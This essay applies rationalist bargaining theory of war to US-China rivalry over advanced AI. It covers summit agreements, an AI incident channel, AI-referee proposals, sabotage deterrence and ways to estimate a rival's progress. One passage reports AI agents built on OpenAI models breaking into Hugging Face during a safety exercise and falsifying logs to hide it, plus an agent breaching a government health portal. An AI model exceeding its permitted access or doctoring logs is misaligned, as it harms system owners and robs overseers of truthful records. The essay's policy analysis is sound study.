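# AI bargaining assistance and the rationalist causes of conflict over advanced AI

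## Why rational rivals can fail to reach a deal

AI bargaining assistance is the use of artificial intelligence to help parties in a dispute reach an agreement. A system might analyse the dispute for one side, mediate between the two, or negotiate on behalf of one of them. Whether it could help states that compete over advanced AI itself, above all the United States and China, depends on why states fail to agree. According to the bargaining theory of war, which is well developed in political science, states fail to agree because each side has reason to hide or distort what it knows, because nobody can enforce their promises, or because they cannot split what they are competing for.

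The theory assumes rational leaders, who weigh the drawbacks and odds of each option and choose the one that serves them best. Scholars who use it know that real leaders misjudge, take offence and play to domestic audiences, but they set this aside to see which causes of conflict remain. Those are the causes that matter for AI. An AI adviser that only improved leaders' reasoning would prevent blunders, but it would not remove the three causes, which can prevent a deal even between leaders who already reason well.

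### The puzzle of costly war

The political scientist James Fearon gave the theory its modern form in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) by asking why wars happen at all. War kills people, costs money and destroys part of what is in dispute. Whatever division a war produces, the two sides could have agreed on it at the start and avoided these losses. Fearon argued that, under very broad conditions, there is a peaceful bargain both sides would prefer to war, whereas earlier scholars commonly held that states sometimes fight because no such bargain exists. He also argued that the popular explanations of war fail to show what stops leaders from finding it.

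Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and the winner takes everything, but each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A does better than war with any share above 0.5, and B does better with any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which negotiators also call the zone of agreement.

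In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *a* and *b*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so the range exists as long as war costs anything. A change in military power shifts the range but does not close it, so an unequal balance of power can explain a harsh settlement but not, by itself, a war. For example, if A has a 0.8 chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, A could hold out for a share between 0.7 and 0.9, and B would still do better to concede it than to fight.

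Fearon's argument so far rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability of victory, even if the sides do not know it. Second, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake (a state that dislikes risk would settle for a little less than the figures above, which widens the range). Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some actual division to fall inside the range. The second assumption fails more easily than it seems, because a leader who expects to lose office, or worse, if he settles may prefer a small chance of victory to any available compromise.

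The sides could settle anywhere in the range from 0.5 to 0.7, whose width equals their combined war costs. Each side wants the end that favors it, so each has a reason to appear stronger, or more willing to fight, than it is.

### Private information

Suppose now that A's true chance of winning is 0.8 because of a weapon that B has not seen, while B estimates it at 0.5 from public information. A will accept no less than 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.6, so no division satisfies both. If B knew what A knows, both would accept any division that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9.

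The bargaining range closes when A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the combined costs of war. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the costs sum to 0.2. If war cost each side 0.2, A would accept 0.6 and B would concede up to 0.7, so a deal would be possible despite the same disagreement. This is one reason to think that nuclear-armed states can disagree substantially about the military balance without going to war over it. Disagreement closes the range only when the two sides are jointly optimistic. If each side underrates itself, the range widens.

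If A tells B about the weapon, B has reason to discount the claim, because an A with only a 0.5 chance of winning would say the same thing. If B believed it, B would raise its offer to 0.7 or more, while an honest A with a 0.5 chance could insist on only 0.4. B needs evidence that a weak A could not produce, but producing it can destroy A's advantage. Fearon gives the example of the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Japan's leaders rated their army's chances far higher than the Russian government did, but to argue the point convincingly they would have had to reveal how they meant to fight. In this theory, private information means that one side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to misstate it.

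Private information makes war possible but not certain. Gartzke (1999) argued against Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why one particular crisis ended in war comes close to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the running example, suppose B believes that A has a 0.5 chance of winning with probability three in four and a 0.8 chance with probability one in four, and that B can make a single final offer. An offer of 0.7 satisfies either kind of A, and B keeps 0.3 for certain. An offer of 0.4 satisfies only the weaker A, so B keeps 0.6 three times in four and otherwise fights the stronger A, which is worth 0.1 to B. The low offer averages 0.475, so a rational B makes it and accepts a one in four chance of war. B makes the same offer in the crises that end in peace and in those that end in war.

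By the same arithmetic, better but still imperfect intelligence about A can raise the risk of war. The generous offer is B's better choice only if B puts the chance that A is strong above 60 per cent. If B starts at 65 per cent, it makes the generous offer and never fights. If an imperfect report then lowers its estimate to 40 per cent, B switches to the low offer and runs a 40 per cent risk of war. Full disclosure would remove that risk in this example.

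### Promises and prizes

In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Suppose neither side is bluffing, and both agree that A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today and will be 0.8 in a few years. They could settle now by giving A 0.6 of what is in dispute. But B can see that A will demand at least 0.7 once it is stronger, and no court could hold A to the deal. B may then choose preventive war, attacking now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Powell (2006) modelled how fast power has to shift before this happens. Fearon described two related problems. One is a large advantage to whoever strikes first, which means neither side can trust the other to hold back. The other is a dispute over something that is itself a source of strength, such as a strategic height, where each concession strengthens the other side for its next demand.

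The third cause is indivisible stakes, meaning a prize that the sides cannot divide in proportions both would accept. If the prize in the example must go entirely to A or to B, A's share can only be 1 or 0, and neither lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Thrones and holy places are the usual illustrations. Fearon gave this cause less weight than the other two, because governments can usually compensate the side that gets less with money or concessions on another issue. Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is actually a commitment problem, since the two sides could draw lots for the prize if each trusted the loser to hand it over.

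### A race as a failed bargain

The same reasoning applies to arms races between states that never go to war. A race also uses up resources and, in many cases, leaves the rivals about where they would have been without it. Suppose the rivals in the example race instead of fighting, A has a 0.6 chance of coming out ahead, and each side loses 0.1 by racing. The bargaining range again runs from 0.5 to 0.7, and the same three causes can prevent a deal. Each side hides its progress, neither can be sure the other would keep to an agreement to stop, and the lead may be hard to divide.

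An AI race differs from a war in three ways. Nobody has to decide to start a race, because rivals race by default when they have no agreement. Each side's odds of winning also change during the race. And the waste is hard to measure, since much of the money spent on AI buys software, medicine and profits that both countries want anyway. Most of the waste comes from haste, when developers skip tests and release systems before they can control them, which raises the chance of an accident that would hurt both sides and everyone else.

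So the width of the range depends on how much leaders think they would lose by racing. If a leader thinks each side would lose only 0.01, the range runs from 0.59 to 0.61, and even a slight disagreement about who is ahead closes it. During the November 2026 summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At their meeting there, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to guard against the technology's safety risks, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Summit remarks are weak evidence of private beliefs. But if the two governments do expect different amounts of harm from an accident, the one that expects less has less reason to make concessions for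 a slowdown.

The two sides might bargain over fairly concrete things, such as the pace of development and safety practice. Pace is the most contentious. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side in talks with Beijing, said in June that China getting ahead was America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government that holds that view will treat a slowdown as a loss unless it can be sure the rival slows equally. Safety practice is an easier subject, because a method for catching a dangerous model before release can protect both countries, and the country that shares it gives up little.

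Chips are easy to divide but harder to bargain over, because the buyer can use them to train models that strengthen its position in later negotiations. In this respect they are like Fearon's strategic heights. American companies design most of the specialised processors that advanced AI needs, and the US government limits which ones China may buy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, which closed off one way for Chinese companies to rent computing power they could not buy. The best processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence is the H200 from the American company Nvidia. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quoted Bessent on how few H200s China has ordered while it builds its own chip industry, which he judged "probably many years behind". China has leverage of its own through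 minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

More than chips may be at stake. Some writers on AI think that a long enough lead could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014). In their argument, AI systems would first take over much of the work of AI research, so that a small lead would compound into a large one. The leader would then turn that lead into weapons, cyber tools and industrial output faster than the rival could copy or steal the technology. Those tools would defeat the rival's means of retaliation, including nuclear missiles, and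 the leader would use the respite to make its position permanent.

Each step in the argument that a lead in AI would bring supremacy is open to doubt. Secrets leak, and engineers elsewhere reproduce results once they know a thing is possible. Armies and factories change slowly, and better software on one side does not make the other's nuclear-armed submarines harmless. But the possibility of supremacy can prevent a deal even between leaders who think it improbable. If the race might end with one side holding everything, a promised share of 0.4 is worth only what the winner later chooses to honour, which is a commitment problem. There is also no evident way to divide supremacy, so the prize may be indivisible too. The United States has the advantage, but China remains close enough to believe that it can catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, in VOA's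 *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That belief gives China more reason to race.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* mentioned this accord when a broader pledge followed in 2026. The 2024 accord is one sentence in each side's account of the summit, with no provision for verification. Neither leader probably gave up much by agreeing to it, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

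The subject returned in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Bessent said there that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", as CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under that mechanism that month, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had already met on AI in Geneva two years earlier.

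When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments gave the talks different names. The Chinese foreign ministry announced an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and hold a "China-US AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November. The White House statement was much the same but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", or SI, which it said the leaders had agreed to adopt. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described both versions, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the American name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

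The incident channel addresses a problem that became clear over the summer. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and tried to hide the traces by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. Had the target been sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Beijing would have had to guess whether it faced an accident or an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, found it unclear how either government could reassure the other in such a case. The difficulty is one of private information. The side whose system escaped knows that it was an accident, but a real attacker would claim the same, so a hotline can deliver the reassurance quickly but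 cannot by itself make it believable.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements do not yet identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account tied to Chinese state television, described more ambitious plans for November in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wrote that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what follows if it fails to report. The consequences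 for failing to report are the only item on any published agenda that deals with broken promises.

In a 10 November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the text of which the Treasury released, Bessent said the American objective toward China was "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). On AI, he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Both projects involve only sharing information, and neither would slow development or limit computing power. Trump had said in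 September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The new chip rule, which Beijing opposed, came six days after the speech. The Commerce Department issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department thus handles both the safety talks and the controls that China most wants lifted. This helps bargaining, since the two sides could trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, but a quarrel over chips can also stall the exchange on accidents.

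Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the Chinese account, pledged greater cooperation on AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not undertake major military action on its own. VOA reported that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and Centrum.cz reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions only the general aim of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar pointed out that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding may have some value as a statement of shared opinion, but it is a very weak commitment because only one side has reported it, orally, and it doesn't define its terms.

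The officials' round was separate from the summit. In Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were working on the agenda and participant list. It is unclear whether the round took place, as neither government's account of it had surfaced by early December. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

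Contacts between the American and Chinese armed forces have grown. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a working group on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and sought strategic stability, but still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times reported his remarks in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year. Colby's assurance concerns what Washington intends now, but no present official can bind his successors, so Beijing also has to consider what a stronger United States might intend later.

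## Three views of what AI could change

Writers on AI and bargaining have considered much larger changes than the information exchanges that Washington and Beijing plan. They disagree about which cause of failed bargains matters most. Some think advanced AI could be the referee that rival states have always lacked. Others think secrecy is a smaller problem than broken promises, because a state that wins a decisive lead can break any promise it made on the way there. Others worry that seeing the race clearly could frighten the losing side into attacking.

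### AI as the missing referee

The 2026 post *Freeing Thucydides* sets out step by step how AI could make a settlement possible. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and its author labels it speculative. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the risk of preventive war between an established power and a rising one. The author credits the central idea to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research.

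The author expects the contest for control of the future to end in one of two ways. One state may grow so quickly with advanced AI that it leaves the others behind. If nobody can tell who will win, every rival would do better to let AI systems negotiate a settlement where states give up military power in exchange for the best terms they can get.

Great powers have never done this because, the author argues, they had nobody to enforce the terms. Citizens can rely on contracts because the state punishes people who break them. Some states have created an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they handed military power to a federal government. But rival great powers have never trusted any institution with enough force to bind them. Such an institution would have to receive each side's secrets and check them safely, and also detect and punish cheating. The author thinks an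 AI could do both. An AI that controlled weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

For this to work, AI systems must be able to construct the deal and leaders must trust them enough to accept it. Opposed goals are not much of an obstacle to constructing a deal, because rational rivals would rather draw lots, weighted by their strength, than bear the losses of a fight. The exception is a state that values its rival's losses for their own sake. Verifying that the systems can be trusted is harder. Engineers cannot tell how a model will behave just by inspecting its weights, the numbers set during training. A system that both sides trained together might contain hidden sabotage, and every tool used to check it needs checking too. The author replies that AI still allows kinds of inspection that human institutions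 do not. Rivals could examine each other's weights, hold them in joint custody, or train a successor together. In a passage quoted in *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, the forecast *AI 2027* describes American and Chinese systems designing a new AI called Consensus-1, whose duty to enforce their treaty overrides any later orders or retraining. This scenario assumes that somebody has solved the problem of making such systems trustworthy.

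The deal does not need perfect verification, because it only has to be better than fighting. In the running example, A can get 0.5 by fighting. Suppose a deal promises A 0.6, but B might cheat undetected and leave A with nothing. A should still sign if it puts the chance of cheating below about 17 per cent. If each side lost 0.3 by fighting instead of 0.1, A could get only 0.3 that way, and it should sign at any chance below 50 per cent. A deal therefore requires less verification when the conflict would be worse. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, since it holds for human inspectors as well as for AI.

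The author does not think trust is a great obstacle either. By the time such deals are possible, armies and economies will run largely on AI, so leaders will already depend on the systems that propose the deal. Small agreements could come first and grow into larger ones. However, a settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties sign it. If the AI systems are loyal to political leaders personally, those leaders could expropriate everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

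The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, relies less on an enforcer. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) gives rough scores to the choices facing two great powers. If both seek security through defence, each scores 95. If only one seeks domination, it scores 100 and the other scores −100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble between those extremes. On these figures, the gamble beats mutual defence only if a state is more than 97.5 per cent sure of winning.

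Drexler (2025) argued in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no government can have anything like that confidence. Researchers keep finding methods that nobody predicted, weapons that work in trials fail in combat, and neither side knows what the other has stolen. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023.

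Drexler's table also shows why states might race anyway. Seeking domination scores better whatever the rival does. It earns 100 instead of 95 against a rival that seeks defence, and a gamble instead of a certain loss against a rival that also seeks domination. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each choose sensibly end up worse off than if both had held back. Drexler's solution is for states to deploy defences on a scale that no attacker could overcome, so that they would not have to rely on their rivals' promises. He expects AI to make this possible by enormously expanding what states can design and build. Each state would check the other's forces through "structured transparency", meaning arrangements that reveal agreed facts and hide the rest.

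Growing wealth would also weaken the motive to gamble. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler supposes that AI multiplies the available resources a thousandfold and that each doubling of a state's resources is worth about the same to it. A state that starts with one unit and ends with 500 of the thousand gains about nine doublings. Ending with 900 would add less than one more. Drexler concedes that such figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil, which is a large concession in the case of Taiwan.

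Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, does not expect governments to change course soon. He proposes a late pivot, in which rivals keep competing while analysts on both sides prepare plans that leaders can adopt once the risks become intolerable. AI would help the analysts compare options, find shared interests and work out terms too complex for unaided negotiators. No single system would have to be impartial, because systems with different biases can check one another.

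A reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that, as the stakes rise, a state unsure of winning may find the uncertainty intolerable and start a war before any AI referee exists. The reader asked the author to show that AI improves coordination faster than it raises the risk of someone taking everything. The author had already admitted that rapid change makes commitment problems worse, and answered only that it also adds to the pressure to negotiate. The same objection applies to Drexler's position. He predicts that verified software and greater productive capacity will come first and mass defences last, so states could build new weapons quickly before they could defend against them.

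### Promises that a winner could break

Even if an AI referee showed Washington and Beijing exactly how far the other's AI had advanced, they might still fail to agree, because making promises credible is a harder problem than uncovering secrets. Each side can learn a good deal about the other's AI without a referee. Satellites show how large a rival's data centres are but not which programs run inside, and a few well-placed spies can supply much of the rest.

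States keep treaties partly because a state that breaks one may lose trade, allies and future agreements, but nobody could impose such penalties on a state with a decisive strategic advantage. China could accept an American superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task) if the United States could guarantee to share the gains and leave other countries alone, and that would be much better for China than a nuclear war. The same is true with the countries reversed, but neither can give that guarantee.

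The running example shows how demanding this is. B can get 0.3 by fighting today. An A that intends to keep its word will offer B at most 0.5, because A can get 0.5 by fighting. B should accept even that offer only if it thinks A is at least 60 per cent likely to honour it after winning everything. A dishonest A can promise 0.5 as easily as an honest one, so B can't judge A's honesty from the size of the offer.

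In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) concluded that states will use force where promises fail. They argued that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state because the rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They expected states to sabotage such a project, first perhaps with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model and, if those fail, with physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claimed that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

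In bargaining theory terms, the threat of sabotage works by stopping the shift in power, so no side can win and none has to promise restraint after victory. Hendrycks and colleagues add measures to keep the threat from starting a war. Governments would explain in advance which steps they would take and in what order, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

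In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the plan against its critics. They doubt that Russia, for example, would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully. They want governments to direct the threat mainly at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had questioned whether one state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

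AI still has a part in this plan, for instance in inspecting data centres, but the threat of sabotage has to come first. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Once each side can damage the other's project, both have a reason to sign agreements and open their data centres to inspection, since the alternative is a hidden race that each treats as an emergency. Without that threat, neither side would believe the terms an AI mediator drafted, even if the terms were excellent.

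The critics' best arguments are that the threat might not work. Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, pointed out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reaches superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it. Iskander Rehman, another RAND researcher, and his colleagues observed that a state loses about as much by giving up the project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat may not persuade anyone to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat is useful even if the rival carries on, because the rival must spend heavily on protection, moves more slowly and reveals its intentions. That is a fair answer, but the threat then only delays the rival, and the commitment problem returns when the rival finishes. Hendrycks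 and Khoja themselves present deterrence as a way to gain some years in which states can build something more stable.

This plan also depends more on information than its emphasis on force suggests, because a government has to know that a recursion is under way before it can sabotage it. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, but even then a government would need good intelligence from inside the rival's laboratories.

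### Knowledge that starts a war

Uncertainty about future power can prevent war. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, and a breakthrough in AI might soon raise it to 0.9, but neither side knows whether the breakthrough will come. Attacking now is worth 0.3 to B. If B waits, assume the two later settle in the middle of the bargaining range, which gives B 0.4 without a breakthrough and 0.1 with one. If both sides put the chance of a breakthrough at one in four, waiting is worth 0.325 to B, so B waits.

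Now suppose an AI forecaster correctly tells both sides whether the breakthrough will come. Three times in four, the news is good and there is no war. One time in four, B learns that waiting is worth only 0.1 and attacks unless A can compensate it in advance. If A cannot, the forecast causes a war that would not have happened without it, even though neither side bluffed and both believed the forecast.

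The result depends on how likely B initially thought a breakthrough was. If both sides had put the chance at one in two, waiting would be worth 0.25 to B, and without a forecast B would attack. The forecaster would then prevent a war half of the time. Accurate forecasts can therefore stop a rival that would otherwise have attacked, but they can also provoke an attack by a rival that was willing to wait.

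Drexler, who wants rivals to verify each other's defences, sees the same danger in knowing who will win. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* he warned that "the very prospect of gaining confidence in winning" could create existential risk, because a nuclear power that expected to lose might take extreme measures. For example, he suggests it might detonate a nuclear weapon high above the sea near its rival's coast, which would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, over hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. A desperate government might gamble that its rival would retaliate only in kind. Drexler therefore wants governments to establish reliable knowledge where it reassures both sides, but to keep the uncertainties that stabilise the rivalry.

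Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both cases show that intelligent people can find an attack reasonable when they expect a rival to grow stronger. But the United States attacked neither country, so the prospect of a stronger rival is not enough by itself to cause a war.

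Disclosure could also harm the leading state, because its lead is vulnerable. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, advanced AI depends on data centres too large and too hot to bury easily, and most laboratories protect their secrets poorly. A state that proves it is ahead also shows rivals that its data centres are worth attacking and its models worth stealing, so it has a good reason to hide its progress even from an honest mediator.

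A close race is also dangerous because it can discourage safety testing. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend another month on safety tests, while one whose rival is catching up may decide not to risk the delay. If both had only a vague idea of the gap, each might keep testing. But a developer that cannot see its rival's progress may also think the gap is smaller than it is and rush unnecessarily.

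Partial information may be the most dangerous kind. In an earlier essay that Mazarr quotes, he and two RAND colleagues wrote that if each side threatened to sabotage the other's AI but could not tell when the critical moment had come, each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AI matches human abilities in general or in the race itself. If ambiguity is the greater danger, better information should help.

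Mazarr himself thinks it would. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. Leaders who saw this would have little reason to attack. He reports that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He therefore recommends gathering as much intelligence as possible about Chinese AI, making formal commitments not to attack each other's progress, and dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure well enough that it could survive an attack.

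The last recommendation contradicts the case for deterrence, because Hendrycks and Khoja want both countries to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that the rival sees it as a drastic escalation. The disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast AI will progress. A well-informed government can probably wait if progress is gradual, but if it is sudden, the government may have only weeks left in which an attack could still succeed.

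### The questions in dispute

These arguments turn on nine questions, some about technology and some about how states behave.

1. Can AI give a government a reliable estimate of a rival's progress? A policy of sabotage depends on one, and Mazarr doubts that intelligence could be good enough to justify starting a war.
2. Can a state prove what its AI can do without giving the technology away? Drexler's structured transparency assumes that it can.
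3. How much of the uncertainty about AI do both sides share? No mediator can reveal what neither government knows, and Drexler thinks this kind of uncertainty is lasting and favours peace.
4. Could an AI intermediary receive both sides' secrets, check them and keep them? The author of *Freeing Thucydides* needs it to do all three.
5. Does AI help people to negotiate better deals? Drexler expects it to find terms that unaided negotiators would miss.
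6. Could AI bind a state that has already won? Hendrycks and his colleagues would use sabotage to prevent any state from reaching that position, while the author of *Freeing Thucydides* would give an AI the power to enforce the deal.
7. Can the rivals divide what they are competing for? Lotteries and great wealth would make division easier, but supremacy may have no substitute.
8. Does a clearer picture of who is ahead calm the rivalry or sharpen it?
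9. Will anyone build the tools for bargaining before a government decides that it can no longer wait?

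## Using AI to estimate a rival's progress

Outsiders can see much of a country's AI effort from satellite images of its data centres and from public information such as power permits, chip sales, research papers, job advertisements and released models. They cannot see developers' algorithms, latest training results or unreleased models, which largely determine who is ahead. Analysts have to infer these from the visible evidence. AI can do much of that work faster and more cheaply, but it has to rely on the same evidence.

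### Data centres, chips and people

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation estimates the size of data centres. Its analysts find a site through news reports and satellite images, then estimate its power capacity from the images, permits and company statements. The cooling equipment indicates roughly how much heat the chips give off. The analysts divide the power by what a typical chip needs to get the number of chips, and from that the computing capacity. TechSpot reported Epoch's estimates for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as roughly 691 megawatts and $18 billion in construction costs. An AI system could count the cooling units in every new image and read every permit, so work that now occupies a small team could be done for a whole country every week.

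Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power capacity is the weakest step in the inference. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch's data, reports that most estimates assume a site runs the chips its owner's suppliers sell most, and that only a few owners disclose what they have installed. This assumption is riskier in China, where developers use both Nvidia and Huawei processors. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), Nvidia's Rubin chip does at least 25 times as much work per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT.

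Computing capacity also doesn't show what a developer does with it. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same site to experiment on models, train them or run them for customers. Suppose two analysts agree on the number of chips, but one thinks the developer used 20 per cent of them for a 60-day training run and the other thinks it used 60 per cent for 100 days. Their estimates of the computing used to train the new model would differ by a factor of five.

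Even an exact figure for the computation used to train a rival's model would be a poor guide to the model's abilities. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 86 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released six months later. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and Grok 4 scored 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch calls its computation estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used more than eight times as much computation as Kimi K2.5. Better methods, which outsiders cannot see, probably account for much of that gap.

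Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia for some time, according to Tom's Hardware, so records of chip purchases and counts of chips inside China would have understated how much they had. An AI system could match customs data, company accounts and rental prices to find some of these rentals, but the new American limits on remote access give everyone involved more reason to hide them.

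A rival can reveal secret work when its researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer published work on nuclear fission, concluded that the United States was building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An AI system could look for similar gaps in the publications of thousands of researchers at once. But AI companies also stop publishing for ordinary commercial reasons, and a government that expects this monitoring can tell its scientists to keep publishing harmless work.

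Staff numbers and electricity are worse guides to a rival's progress. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, examined both in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace missing chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had about a twentieth of the staff of the American company Anthropic. Qian argues that Americans keep mistaking resources and ambitions for capabilities, and so believe that China is catching up even when tests show a steady lag. An AI analyst trained on American commentary about China could easily repeat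 the mistake.

### Testing the models themselves

Released models are the best evidence of a rival's progress, because an outsider can run them. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so American and British officials can test them on their own machines. The usual way to estimate the gap is to find the older American model that performs about as well and count the months between the two release dates.

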